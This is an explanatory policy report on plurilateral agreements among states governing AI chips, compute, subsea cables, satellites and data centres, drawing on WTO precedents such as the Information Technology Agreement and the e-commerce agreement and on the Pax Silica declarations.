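# Plurilateral agreements on AI compute, subsea cables, satellites and links between national digital systems

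## What these agreements would govern, and what exists today

A plurilateral agreement is one among a chosen group of three or more states, but not all states. Governments have written such agreements for decades, mostly on trade. Some have recently begun to use them, or looser arrangements like them, for AI inputs, the physical things that artificial intelligence needs: chips, the minerals and machines used to make them, energy, data centres and network links. "Compute" usually means the computing power that the chips supply.

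A bilateral agreement has two parties, as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union did. A universal agreement, such as the United Nations Charter, includes practically every state. Plurilateral agreements fall between the two. The term is most common in trade, where *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization* defines it strictly as any agreement between more than two and fewer than all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body whose rules underlie most world trade. A familiar example is the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose parties open part of their public purchasing to one another's suppliers. It binds only the members that signed it or joined later. The US Trade Representative's page *WTO Government Procurement Agreement* lists 21 parties, counting the European Union and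 its member states as one. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Amending the Agreement on Government Procurement* also records a ratification by North Macedonia in September 2023, so the number is probably now 22. According to the WTO's *Plurilaterals*, four plurilateral agreements remained when the organisation was established in 1995, and the two on dairy products and bovine meat ended in 1997.

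Some lawyers define the term more narrowly. Dimitropoulos, Chen and Chaisse (2025), in *Plurilateralism*, accept the wide meaning as standard in international law but reserve the word for binding agreements on a single sector, made by some members of a larger organisation or treaty within its framework. That excludes preferential trade deals and informal coalitions. It would also exclude much of what governments have done about AI inputs so far, since compute has no parent organisation and the best-known initiative is a declaration. The wider meaning is therefore more useful here, provided one checks whether each text is binding.

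### The path of one AI request

Suppose a clerk at a clinic in Fortaleza, on Brazil's north-east coast, asks a chatbot running in a data centre in Portugal to summarise a leaflet. The request travels by radio from the clerk's phone to a mast, then through fibre under the street. Telecommunications companies run that network under licence from Anatel, the Brazilian regulator, often with equipment from foreign makers such as Nokia, Ericsson or Huawei.

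From a clinic deep in the Amazon, the first leg might go by satellite instead. Starlink, a subsidiary of the American company SpaceX, is the most likely owner of that link. It needs a licence from the US communications regulator for its satellites and another from Anatel to serve Brazilian customers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, coordinates the frequencies. *Building a European industrial offer on digital connectivity* (Muscat, Pearson and Teevan, 2026) reports that Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites in orbit. The European Union's planned alternative, IRIS², will have about 290.

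Data still rarely crosses oceans by satellite. Subsea cables carry around 95% of global data flows, according to Muscat and colleagues. The cable on this route is EllaLink, which connects Brazil directly to Portugal. An Irish company operates it, and the French manufacturer Alcatel Submarine Networks installed it. The French state bought Alcatel Submarine Networks from Nokia at the end of 2024. Brazil and Portugal each control the landing on their own shore, and the law of the sea governs the stretch between.

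The data centre is a building full of servers, with the electricity and cooling to keep them running. A cloud company usually owns it. Portuguese authorities decide on the site and the grid connection, and European Union law governs much of what happens to the data inside. The constraints on data centres tend to be local. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, lists slow permits, congested grids, scarce cooling water and opposition from residents. A January 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, put the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

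The chip that computes the answer comes last. It was probably designed by an American firm and made by a Taiwanese one, with memory from South Korea and production machines from the Netherlands and Japan. The United States requires export licences for many advanced chips, so the sale of this one may have needed American approval.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns the most, with around five million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total. These estimates cover only chips from five manufacturers. They also track ownership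 rather than location, so an American company's total may include chips in Portugal, under Portuguese and European law.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A compute rule that covered only AI developers would therefore miss the firms that hold the hardware.

### Why states worry about their suppliers

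Most dependence in ordinary commerce raises no concern. The concern here is chokepoints, the few places or suppliers that carry so much of the traffic or trade that whoever controls them can cut others off.

Farrell and Newman (2019) gave the standard account of this, which they call "weaponized interdependence". They argue that large networks tend to grow a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can coerce others by watching what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or by shutting an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect"). Even a large state needs legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub's owner orders. Their two cases differ on this point. In the messaging system that banks use for transfers, the United States and its allies could both watch and exclude. On the internet, American law allowed the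 government to demand information from companies but not to make them cut another country off.

That second condition matters for AI because export-control law provides the power to exclude others from chips, a power that Farrell and Newman found missing for the internet. The condition also gives a cable like EllaLink a value beyond speed, since traffic that bypasses North America is harder to monitor from there. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition more broadly, as one in which any "actor" can exploit its position in a network for bargaining advantage. This definition can include companies, which seems right for a satellite network that one firm owns.

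Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose earlier work Farrell and Newman set out to answer, were more hopeful. They held that global networks have several hubs, that dependence runs both ways, and that inequalities between countries shrink as others fill the gaps. Events have partly supported them. Farrell and Newman concede in a later *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, that the United States must now protect itself in a world where other powers hold chokepoints too. But governments still use dependence as leverage, and because it runs both ways, more of them can do so.

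Edward Fishman, writing in Foreign Affairs in 2026, argues that control of a supply must be close to a monopoly before it can be used as a weapon. Nvidia meets that standard, with more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and so does China, which refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. The Nvidia figure is presumably a share of sales, because Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips, which it makes largely for itself, come to almost four million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of all capacity. Cable-laying does not meet the standard. Alcatel Submarine Networks, the largest supplier, installed 29% of the systems completed between 2021 and 2025, so buyers have alternatives. The chokepoints for cables are more often geographical, as in the Red Sea and the Suez Canal. Data centres are an intermediate case, because no single cloud company has a monopoly but the five largest owners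 of compute are all under the same government's jurisdiction.

### Wanting both control and connection

Tanner and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that full self-sufficiency, in which a country owns the whole chain, is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". They examine each layer, from minerals and energy through chips, networks and data centres to data, models and applications, along with talent and regulation, which affect every layer. Different countries dominate different layers, and a shortage in one layer limits those above it. The European Union consumes about 20% of the world's microchips and makes 9%, mostly older types, although a Dutch company, ASML, dominates the market for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Tanner and colleagues rank China among the leaders in every layer, but even China is described in their account of chip production as a maker of older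 generations.

They therefore treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, using the term for strategies that increase a country's ability to make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure. They recommend "managed interdependence" rather than self-sufficiency. A government would map its dependencies and ask of each layer whether a disruption there would stall the rest, whether policy could improve matters within about three to five years, whether alternative suppliers exist, and, if not, whether contracts, rules or technical design could limit the exposure. It would then spread its purchases across partners and insist on systems that work together and let it switch suppliers.

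The study's rankings rest partly on its authors' judgement. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both institutes, and Brookings also lists TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, as a donor. Advice to keep buying abroad suits firms that sell abroad, though the study discloses the donations and denies that they influenced its findings. The central claim still seems safe enough, because concentration figures from other sources support it. The recommendation of managed interdependence is more open to doubt, because it works only if partners keep supplying under pressure, and the study concedes that contractual safeguards with cloud companies have limits in a geopolitical crisis. Only a company's government can promise never to order it to stop supplying, which is the best reason for an agreement between states.

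A sovereign digital system is a network, data store or AI service that a state runs or controls under its own law. Examples include India's Aadhaar identity system and Pix, the Brazilian central bank's instant-payment system, which has roughly 172 million users. Governments want this control partly for security. An army that analyses its data on a foreign company's cloud must consider leaks and remote interference, and a foreign court may be able to compel the provider to hand over data. Governments also want AI models that handle their own languages well, which is the purpose of Singapore's SEA-LION project for South-East Asia.

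Yet the same governments need links to systems abroad. Much of the data-centre capacity that serves Singapore is now built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Some states keep official data abroad under agreed legal protection, an arrangement known as a digital embassy. An interconnection is any link through which two separately governed systems exchange data, requests or services, and its terms decide how much control each side keeps. Under a 2024 partnership in the United Arab Emirates between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company close to the state, the Emirati side owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft operates it and takes on compliance duties under an intergovernmental assurance agreement. Tanner and colleagues observe that the country gained advanced compute at home but, despite this ownership, gave up many decisions on governance and security to an American company.

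### What exists for each input

The table sets the main international instruments against the inputs on the clerk's path. "Binding" means binding on the states that have joined.

| Input | Instrument | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | Pax Silica declaration (2025) | Voluntary | Creates no legal duties |
| Minerals | Quad Critical Minerals Initiative (2025) | Voluntary | Four states: the United States, India, Japan and Australia |
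| Data centres and their power | None specific to AI | National and EU law only | Each government decides on sites and grid access |
| Subsea cables | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) | Binding | The United States is not a party |
| Subsea cables | Joint government statements on cable security | Voluntary | Statements of principle |
| Satellite links | ITU Radio Regulations | Binding | Deal with frequencies and orbits, not with who may buy service |
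| Digital links | Electronic Commerce Agreement (67 WTO members) | Proposed as WTO law | Other members have blocked its addition to WTO rules |
| AI services | Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding | Concerned mainly with public-sector uses, not hardware |

The binding rules for cables and satellites are close to universal, and governments wrote them for communications in general. The newer texts on chips and minerals are plurilateral and voluntary. The one recent attempt at a large binding plurilateral agreement on digital trade has met objections, more over its WTO status than its content. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that at a WTO meeting in July 2026, Pakistan had no objection to the substance but objected to the participants' plan to rely on the WTO's director-general and staff without the other members'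 consent. The United States and Brazil, which normally support agreements among part of the membership, also raised questions.

No binding instrument in the table covers all the inputs. Pax Silica comes closest to covering them all, since it refers to the full AI "stack", but it is only a declaration. The Council of Europe convention is legally binding but does not cover hardware. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It sorts international bodies by whether they deal with infrastructure, models and software, or the use of AI in society, and notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft work in all three areas. No single national or international organisation can cover everything these companies do.

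Sabbah and Uziel would rather see states with similar values start among themselves than have the United Nations fill the gap, so they welcome Pax Silica. They think the United Nations is too slow, and they fear that undemocratic states would gain undue weight there. Both work for Israel's National Digital Agency, and Israel signed the Pax Silica declaration, so they write as participants. They also point out that the inputs may not stay separate. Companies are working on data centres in orbit, where chips would be subject to the rules for both compute and space.

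## Choosing the legal form and the members

A group of states that wants rules for chips, cables or satellites can write them as a treaty, an agreement inside the WTO, matching national rules, or a political declaration. The form determines how soon the rules apply, whether a government breaks the law by ignoring them, and how easily it can leave.

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. After signing, most governments need their parliament's approval before they can ratify, or formally accept, the treaty. This can go quickly when there are few parties. Singapore, New Zealand and Chile signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in June 2020, and by January 2021 it was in force between Singapore and New Zealand. *Digital Plurilateralism in International Economic Law* (Dimitropoulos, 2025) highlights the agreement's open structure, which lets the parties develop separate modules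 and admit new members. Admission takes longer. South Korea, for example, applied in 2021 and joined in 2024. Drafters also choose the terms of exit, usually a notice period.

Governments can instead coordinate changes to their own laws without a joint text. The Netherlands and Japan tightened export licensing for chipmaking machines in 2023, after the United States had tightened its own. A ministry can often make such a change by regulation within months, without ratification. Companies are then legally bound, because breaking an export rule is an offence under domestic law. But the governments have no obligation to one another, so any of them can repeal its rule without breaching international law.

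A political declaration is the quickest form. Ministers can sign it on the day they agree, as they did with Pax Silica, but a government that changes its mind can simply stop following it. Some declarations have still led to binding law. The Information Technology Agreement began as a ministerial declaration in 1996, and the Agreement on Electronic Commerce grew out of a joint statement in 2017.

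An agreement inside the WTO comes with a secretariat, committees and a dispute procedure, which the parties to a new treaty would have to set up themselves. However, any of the WTO's 166 members can veto one kind of WTO agreement, so the table needs separate rows for the two kinds.

| Form | Speed | Binding? | Ratification | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty outside the WTO | Months to years | Yes, between its parties | Usually, under each state's own law | On the notice that the treaty sets |
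| WTO agreement for its parties only | Slow, since no WTO member may object | Yes, between its parties | National acceptance plus WTO consensus | On the notice that the agreement sets |
| WTO promises made to all members | Depends on reaching enough of the trade | Yes, towards every WTO member | Each participant amends its own list of commitments | Hard: affected suppliers can seek compensation |
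| Parallel national rules | Weeks to months | On companies, not between states | None | Repeal at home |
| Political declaration | Immediate | No | None | Stop taking part |

### Two models from the WTO

In December 1996, 28 WTO members and prospective members declared that they would abolish tariffs on information technology products. According to Dimitropoulos, the cuts would begin only once participants accounting for 90% of world trade in those products had accepted. They soon reached that share, and the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) came into force in 1997. It covers semiconductors and the machines that make them, so a binding plurilateral agreement on some AI inputs already exists. But it deals with import duties and leaves governments free to decide which exports need a licence.

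The ITA has 84 signatories, according to the WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026). The original agreement removed duties on 203 products. An expansion agreed in 2015 added 201 more, and 56 members have joined it. Panama and Viet Nam asked to join the expansion in 2026.

Every WTO member has a schedule, a list of the highest tariffs it may charge. Each ITA participant set the tariffs on the covered products to zero in its own schedule. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, a benefit that a member gives to one other member must go to all of them, so exporters in all 166 members can sell these products duty-free in the participants' markets. The participants did not need the consent of governments outside the agreement, because those governments gave up nothing and their exporters gained.

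This is also why the ITA has free riders, countries that take the benefit without contributing. Suppose world trade in a product is worth $100 billion, and participants account for $90 billion of it. Firms from the remaining countries get duty-free access while their own governments keep their tariffs. The participants lose their bargaining power over a tenth of the trade, which they can tolerate. At 50% coverage they would lose it over half, and each would do better to wait for the others to move first. The 90% threshold protected early participants from that risk, because nobody had to cut tariffs until countries covering 90% of the trade had agreed to. *Plurilateral Trade Agreements* (Adlung and Mamdouh, 2017) reports that such agreements usually require a market share of 80% or more, and regards this as a demanding test. Governments may be less patient with free riders now than in 1996.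 An analysis published by the London School of Economics finds tolerance of free riding "increasingly in short supply" among developed economies.

Governments used the ITA method for telecommunications and financial services in 1997, but how far it can be applied beyond tariffs is disputed. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation critical of plurilateral deals, argues that the ITA only removed duties on listed products and so sets no precedent for new regulatory rules. IELP Blog's *Scheduling Is the Ace in the Hole* (2025) explains that a member that wants to add services commitments must circulate them to the whole membership, and any member that considers itself affected has 45 days to object.

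By contrast, parties to the Government Procurement Agreement do not have to extend its benefits to outsiders. This prevents free riding and gives outsiders a reason to join, but it also means that a firm from a non-party can lose a contract to a worse bid from a party's firm. The WTO's founding agreement allows such closed arrangements if they appear in its Annex 4, but members can add a new one only by consensus, which means that no member present formally objects. It makes sense to require outsiders' permission for an agreement that treats them worse, but not for one that does them no harm. Members gave that permission to the procurement agreement as part of the founding package, and CFR's *How India Disrupts and Navigates the WTO* observes that India, the most persistent opponent of newer plurilateral agreements, has raised no similar objection to this one.

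Rules for AI inputs could follow either model, depending on their content. A promise to speed up permits for cable repair ships would resemble the ITA, since it would not harm outsiders. Shared access to a pool of compute would resemble the procurement agreement, because the pool is limited and its members would want to keep it for themselves. An agreement to withhold chips from certain buyers would fit neither model, because it would take something away from outsiders who would never consent. Its members would have to stay outside the WTO's structure and rely on the WTO's security exception if anyone complained.

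### What happened to the e-commerce agreement

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce is the best recent test of whether a large group can still get a closed agreement into the WTO. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) gives its history. In December 2017, 71 WTO members agreed to explore the subject, and in January 2019, 77 members announced negotiations. Negotiators finished the text in July 2024. It bans customs duties on electronic transmissions and sets common rules for areas such as electronic signatures, consumer protection and spam. The backers asked the WTO's General Council to add the agreement to Annex 4 in February 2025 and again in December, but failed to get consensus both times.

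Even a few objectors can block an agreement. India is separately blocking an investment agreement that 131 members support, according to Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026).

The e-commerce group's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (WTO, 2026), issued in March 2026 at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, announced that participants would ratify the agreement and apply it among themselves while still seeking a place in Annex 4. An added annex copies the WTO's dispute rules into the agreement, so parties can use them without the WTO's approval. In *WTO advances world's first digital trade rules despite opposition*, a senior European diplomat calls the move a message to India and others that the group will go ahead even if they use the consensus rule to block it.

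The organisers counted 66 participants, covering about 70% of global trade, in a joint statement co-issued by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2026). Later documents give 67, presumably because they count the European Union, a WTO member in its own right, as well as its 27 states. The group would have been too small to start under the ITA's 90% standard. The United States is the largest absentee, although the first Trump administration pressed for these talks in 2017 (Kanth, 2026, *MC14*). Washington has since launched a separate pact on duty-free electronic transmissions, with 19 members. Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses* links the pact to the end of a WTO-wide ban on such duties.

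The agreement will take effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. An acceptance by the European Union counts as 27, one for each member state, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. Without the EU, the other 39 participants would fall six short even if all of them accepted, so the EU nearly has a veto over when the agreement begins. Its own procedure takes time because the Council needs the European Parliament's consent. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, reports that Switzerland's public consultation runs until 28 January 2027. The backers are aiming for mid-2027, according to WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. That would be nearly ten years after the first statement and about three years after the text was ready.

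The participants' decision to keep using the WTO's staff caused a second argument. The agreement names the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, as its depositary, the official who keeps the original text and receives acceptances. Mohamadieh (2026), in *The unravelling of the WTO’s institutional sanctity*, argues that the WTO's charter gives the director-general this role for WTO agreements only, and that this one is not a WTO agreement. The WTO's staff replied, in a statement quoted by Third World Network, that nothing in the charter forbids it. The charter's silence allows both readings. Mohamadieh's practical point, that the participants could have asked one of their own governments to do the job, is harder to answer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has three governments as depositaries. Naming a government would be an easy way for an agreement on AI inputs to avoid the dispute.

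On 24 September the participants answered India's questions in writing. The General Council meeting on 5 and 6 October 2026 brought the agreement no nearer to Annex 4. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the United States criticised Okonjo-Iweala for accepting the role, arguing that she had no authority to do so without consensus, and that the EU defended her. The meeting ended without any concrete decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that on 30 November Okonjo-Iweala told members that no area of negotiation had yet returned to substantive talks. The next ministerial conference is not due until 2028.

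On 16 September India circulated principles for safeguards under which it might accept plurilateral agreements, days after a BRICS summit in New Delhi had called for "appropriate pathways" for them. But India left the safeguards themselves for later, and Trade β Blog reports that experts disagree about whether its position has softened. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) describes proposals to change the consensus rule, either by opening a route into Annex 4 without every member's agreement or by attaching consequences to an objection. India and the African Group, among others, insist on keeping the rule as it stands. Since changing it would itself need wide agreement, drafters of an AI agreement should probably not plan on a change.

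The text of the e-commerce agreement is still useful as a model. Any WTO member may join, non-parties may attend its committee as observers, and a party can leave on 60 days' notice. Article 34 lets a state decline to apply the agreement to another party when either of them joins, so rivals can both belong without having obligations to each other under it. The agreement's coverage is less useful as a model because it excludes government procurement, services that governments supply as public authorities, and most information that governments hold. These exclusions would leave out much of what happens inside a sovereign digital system.

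### Who has to be in the group

The first states to recruit are those that control the chokepoints, because a rule on advanced chips would have little effect without the places that design and make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 65% of the output of the world's foundries, the factories that produce chips to other firms' designs, according to *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025). The legal form affects whether Taiwan can join. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it would have difficulty signing an ordinary treaty with them. But the WTO admits separate customs territories, and Taiwan belongs to it as "Chinese Taipei". A Taiwanese official chairs the committee on the ITA's expansion. A group that wanted Taiwan's signature on a binding text would need to admit customs territories in the same way. If the members adopted parallel national rules instead, Taiwan could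 take part by changing its own.

The next states to consider are those that could undercut the rule, which are easy to overlook if their market share is small today. Suppose four states make all of the world's AI chips, a million H100-equivalents a year. Three of them, which together make 900,000, agree not to sell to a certain buyer until it accepts inspections. The fourth makes the other 100,000 and stays out of the agreement. The buyer wants 60,000 a year and, before the agreement, bought them all from the three members.

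| Sales per year (H100-equivalents) | Before the agreement | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members to the restricted buyer | 60,000 | 0 |
| Members to everyone else | 840,000 | 900,000 |
| Absent supplier to the restricted buyer | 0 | 60,000 |
| Absent supplier to everyone else | 100,000 | 40,000 |

The restricted buyer still gets its 60,000 chips, because the absent supplier diverts them from its old customers, probably at a higher price. Those customers buy replacements from the members, who now have 60,000 to spare, and the other buyers still receive 940,000 in total. The agreement covers 90% of supply, the share that was enough to start the ITA, but its only effect is to make the absent supplier richer.

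An outsider to a tariff agreement can enjoy its benefits without destroying them, but an outsider to a restriction can cancel its effect for everyone by supplying the restricted buyer. Members of a restriction should therefore compare how much absent suppliers could divert with how much the buyer needs, rather than rely on their own share of world supply. If the buyer wanted 400,000 chips and the absent supplier could provide only a quarter of them, the agreement would have some effect, at least until higher prices paid for a new factory.

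The example is too pessimistic in assuming that one maker's chips are as good as another's. Weymouth notes that CUDA, Nvidia's own programming interface, has become the usual standard for AI development, so a buyer forced onto other chips may have to rewrite software as well as pay more. The difficulty of switching gives the members time, but this advantage may not last long, because a restriction gives both the buyer and the supplier outside the agreement a reason to build an alternative.

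One response is to require named suppliers to accept the agreement before it takes effect. That closes the gap but gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some still have not. A safer design might let the agreement begin with a smaller group and suspend the costly obligations until the missing suppliers join.

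States that depend on the input matter to an agreement, even though they have little to withhold and are therefore the easiest to leave out. A country that buys chips freely from the members can resell them, or rent them out through a data centre, to a buyer that the members have cut off. Its customs officers and company registers may be the only means of detecting this, and its government will ask what it gets in return for helping. A club holds together when its members receive a benefit that it can keep from outsiders and that outweighs the burden of obeying the rules. Reliable access to chips or compute could be such a benefit. A group that offers only greater safety from misused AI should expect free riders, because everyone would enjoy that safety whether or not they had joined.

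### Starting closed or starting open

Weymouth's essay is the main recent argument that such groups are already forming and are likely to be exclusive. Weymouth argues that a few firms control the chips, compute and leading models on which everyone else depends, and that trade law gives states little power over these firms because it was written to discipline governments. No government has all the inputs either, so states form what Weymouth calls "techno-blocs", coalitions that coordinate control over key AI inputs while excluding others. The companies belong to these blocs too, and offer technology in return for energy, capital or favourable rules. Weymouth thinks that the participants generally gain, but that these deals are replacing common rules with strategic and "often illiberal" alignments.

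The role of firms is the most troubling part of this for anyone who wants open membership. Large multinationals used to lobby for open markets, but according to Weymouth, leading AI companies increasingly side with governments, sometimes for protectionist ends. A company whose home state belongs to a group has a reason to oppose admitting its competitors' home states, even if the agreement has an accession clause.

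Bernard Hoekman and Charles Sabel argue in *Open Plurilateral Agreements* that small groups can be the best choice, not just a fallback when universal consensus fails. Regulatory problems, including those in the digital economy, call for governments to compare practices and learn which ones work. They can do this without every WTO member or the package deals typical of trade rounds. *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization*, a study published by the British government, adds that if open agreements fail, the likely results are discriminatory clubs or no progress, rather than universal rules.

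The record partly supports this view. The ITA has tripled its membership since 1996, though Dimitropoulos reports that no least-developed country had joined. A tariff agreement is also easier to join than one that requires inspections. The e-commerce agreement fits poorly with the idea of rival blocs, since its participants include China as well as Japan, South Korea, Israel and the EU. Weymouth allows for this, because states can belong to several blocs at once. Still, the agreement's membership suggests that divisions over chips need not extend to all digital matters.

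How open a group can be depends on its subject. Rules for repairing cables or connecting payment systems become more valuable with each new member, so there is little reason to keep anyone out. But one careless member can give buyers a way around a restriction on chips, so founders have good reason to begin with a few states and admit others only after checking their controls. This temporary exclusion may become permanent. Founders could reduce that risk by publishing the entry conditions at the start, setting a deadline for decisions on applications, and letting applicants observe meetings in the meantime, as the e-commerce agreement does.

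China has promoted its own proposal as open. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Its stated aims were to share AI technology and experience, particularly with developing countries, and to bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together while respecting each country's sovereignty. The Chinese government presented the idea to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany. Attending did not make these countries members, and China did not list any founders when it announced the proposal.

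Li's proposal set out purposes but no binding obligations on chips, compute or inspections. It was a political initiative to create an organisation, and only a charter could settle who votes, who pays and how a member leaves. The proposal appeals to states that depend on others for AI because it offers them technology and a say in decisions. But China is also a major supplier with its own export controls, and it has not committed to keep supplying states that join.

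## Writing rules for chips and computing power

A group of states can write three kinds of rules about compute. It can promise its members a steady supply of chips, deny chips to outsiders, or limit how anyone may use chips. One agreement could contain all three, but they need different members and clauses, and they can conflict.

Suppose a data centre operator in Johor orders 20,000 advanced chips. A supply rule would stop the exporting government from holding back the shipment during a shortage so that its own companies could buy first. A denial rule would require that government to refuse the sale if the operator meant to rent the chips to a buyer on an agreed list. A use rule would apply after delivery, and might require the operator to get approval before using all 20,000 chips for a single training run, the long computation that produces an AI model.

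A supply promise is worth having even if some producers don't join, since a buyer with two reliable suppliers is better off than a buyer with none. It needs buyers as members because they would notice a breach and complain. A denial rule needs every producer that could supply the restricted buyer instead, plus any country through which chips could be resold, but not the buyer itself. A use rule needs that same buyer as a member if it has enough compute to be worth restraining. China is the main target of American denial rules and would be an indispensable party to a use rule, but a government that has just lost its chip supply is unlikely to accept limits on the chips it still has.

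Rules on denial, use and supply also need different clauses. A denial rule requires a common list of goods, licensing, and some way to stop one member from making a sale that another has refused. A use rule must define the activity it limits and name an authority that can refuse permission to a member's own companies. The best model for supply is the Agreement on an International Energy Program (1974), a binding treaty that a group of oil-consuming states signed after the 1973 embargo. Its members hold emergency stocks and share oil if the group loses 7% or more of its supply. Chips lose their value too quickly for large stockpiles to make sense, so members of a chip agreement would have to share current production instead.

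### What Pax Silica's signatories owe each other

The US State Department leads Pax Silica, the largest attempt so far to organise states around chips. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven governments that signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Several early accounts add the Netherlands, which took part in the summit but did not sign until June 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories in January 2026, according to the Hudson Institute, and India followed in February.

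The second summit, in Washington in June 2026, brought in the largest group. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU on 25 June. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Germany and Greece had also joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to sign that week. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, while Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two figures agree if Taiwan takes part without having signed, which seems likely but is unconfirmed.

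The initiative has produced three main texts, all of them political declarations.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, about 25 by August 2026 | Shared aims for the whole AI supply chain |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 countries and regions | Light regulation, joint research, investment and exports |
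| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Definitions of what to protect, and five proposed working groups |

The founding declaration fills less than two pages in the copy attached to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Its signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". They come closest to promising supply when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. On withholding sensitive technologies, they acknowledge only that cooperation matters in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government's existing policy in place. The declaration does not address the use of compute.

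If chips ran short in 2027 and American companies bought the whole output of a factory that Japanese companies also relied on, Japan could point to the declaration's sentence about access, and the US government could reply that it had endeavoured to honour it. The declaration sets no quantity or deadline for judging that reply, and creates no body to judge it. The signatories have no legal obligations to each other under the declaration, so it has no exit clause and doesn't need one. They do have a political obligation to hear each other's complaints, and perhaps to explain themselves when they act against the declared aims.

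Even the declaration's wording is not quite settled. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version than Japan's in December 2025. Its second paragraph recalls President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy under American leadership. Signatories to that version want to reduce "coercive" dependencies, rather than the "excessive" ones in Japan's copy. They also seek to build "only" trusted networks, outside the control of "countries or entities of concern", a phrase that Japan's copy omits. The Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration* matches the Japanese text. None of these copies carries signatures, so they do not show which governments accepted which wording. A treaty would have a depositary and an authentic text to prevent this uncertainty. A country that trades heavily with China could sign the softer version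 more easily, but it would also be committing to less.

The second text is separate from the first, although some reports treat them as one and give Pax Silica 35 members. Bahrain signed the June statement without joining Pax Silica, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) notes. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, governments support regulation that promotes investment, plan joint research on energy and minerals, and agree to explore exporting their AI technology together. They also intend to widen access to compute, again without figures. Nothing in the statement is binding, so a state could sign it and still restrict dangerous uses of compute. But anyone hoping to make Pax Silica a forum for rules on using compute would be starting from a statement that favours fewer of them.

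On 15 November 2026 a smaller group, made up of the seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten agree to protect two classes of asset. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" covers ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Five proposed working groups would work on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

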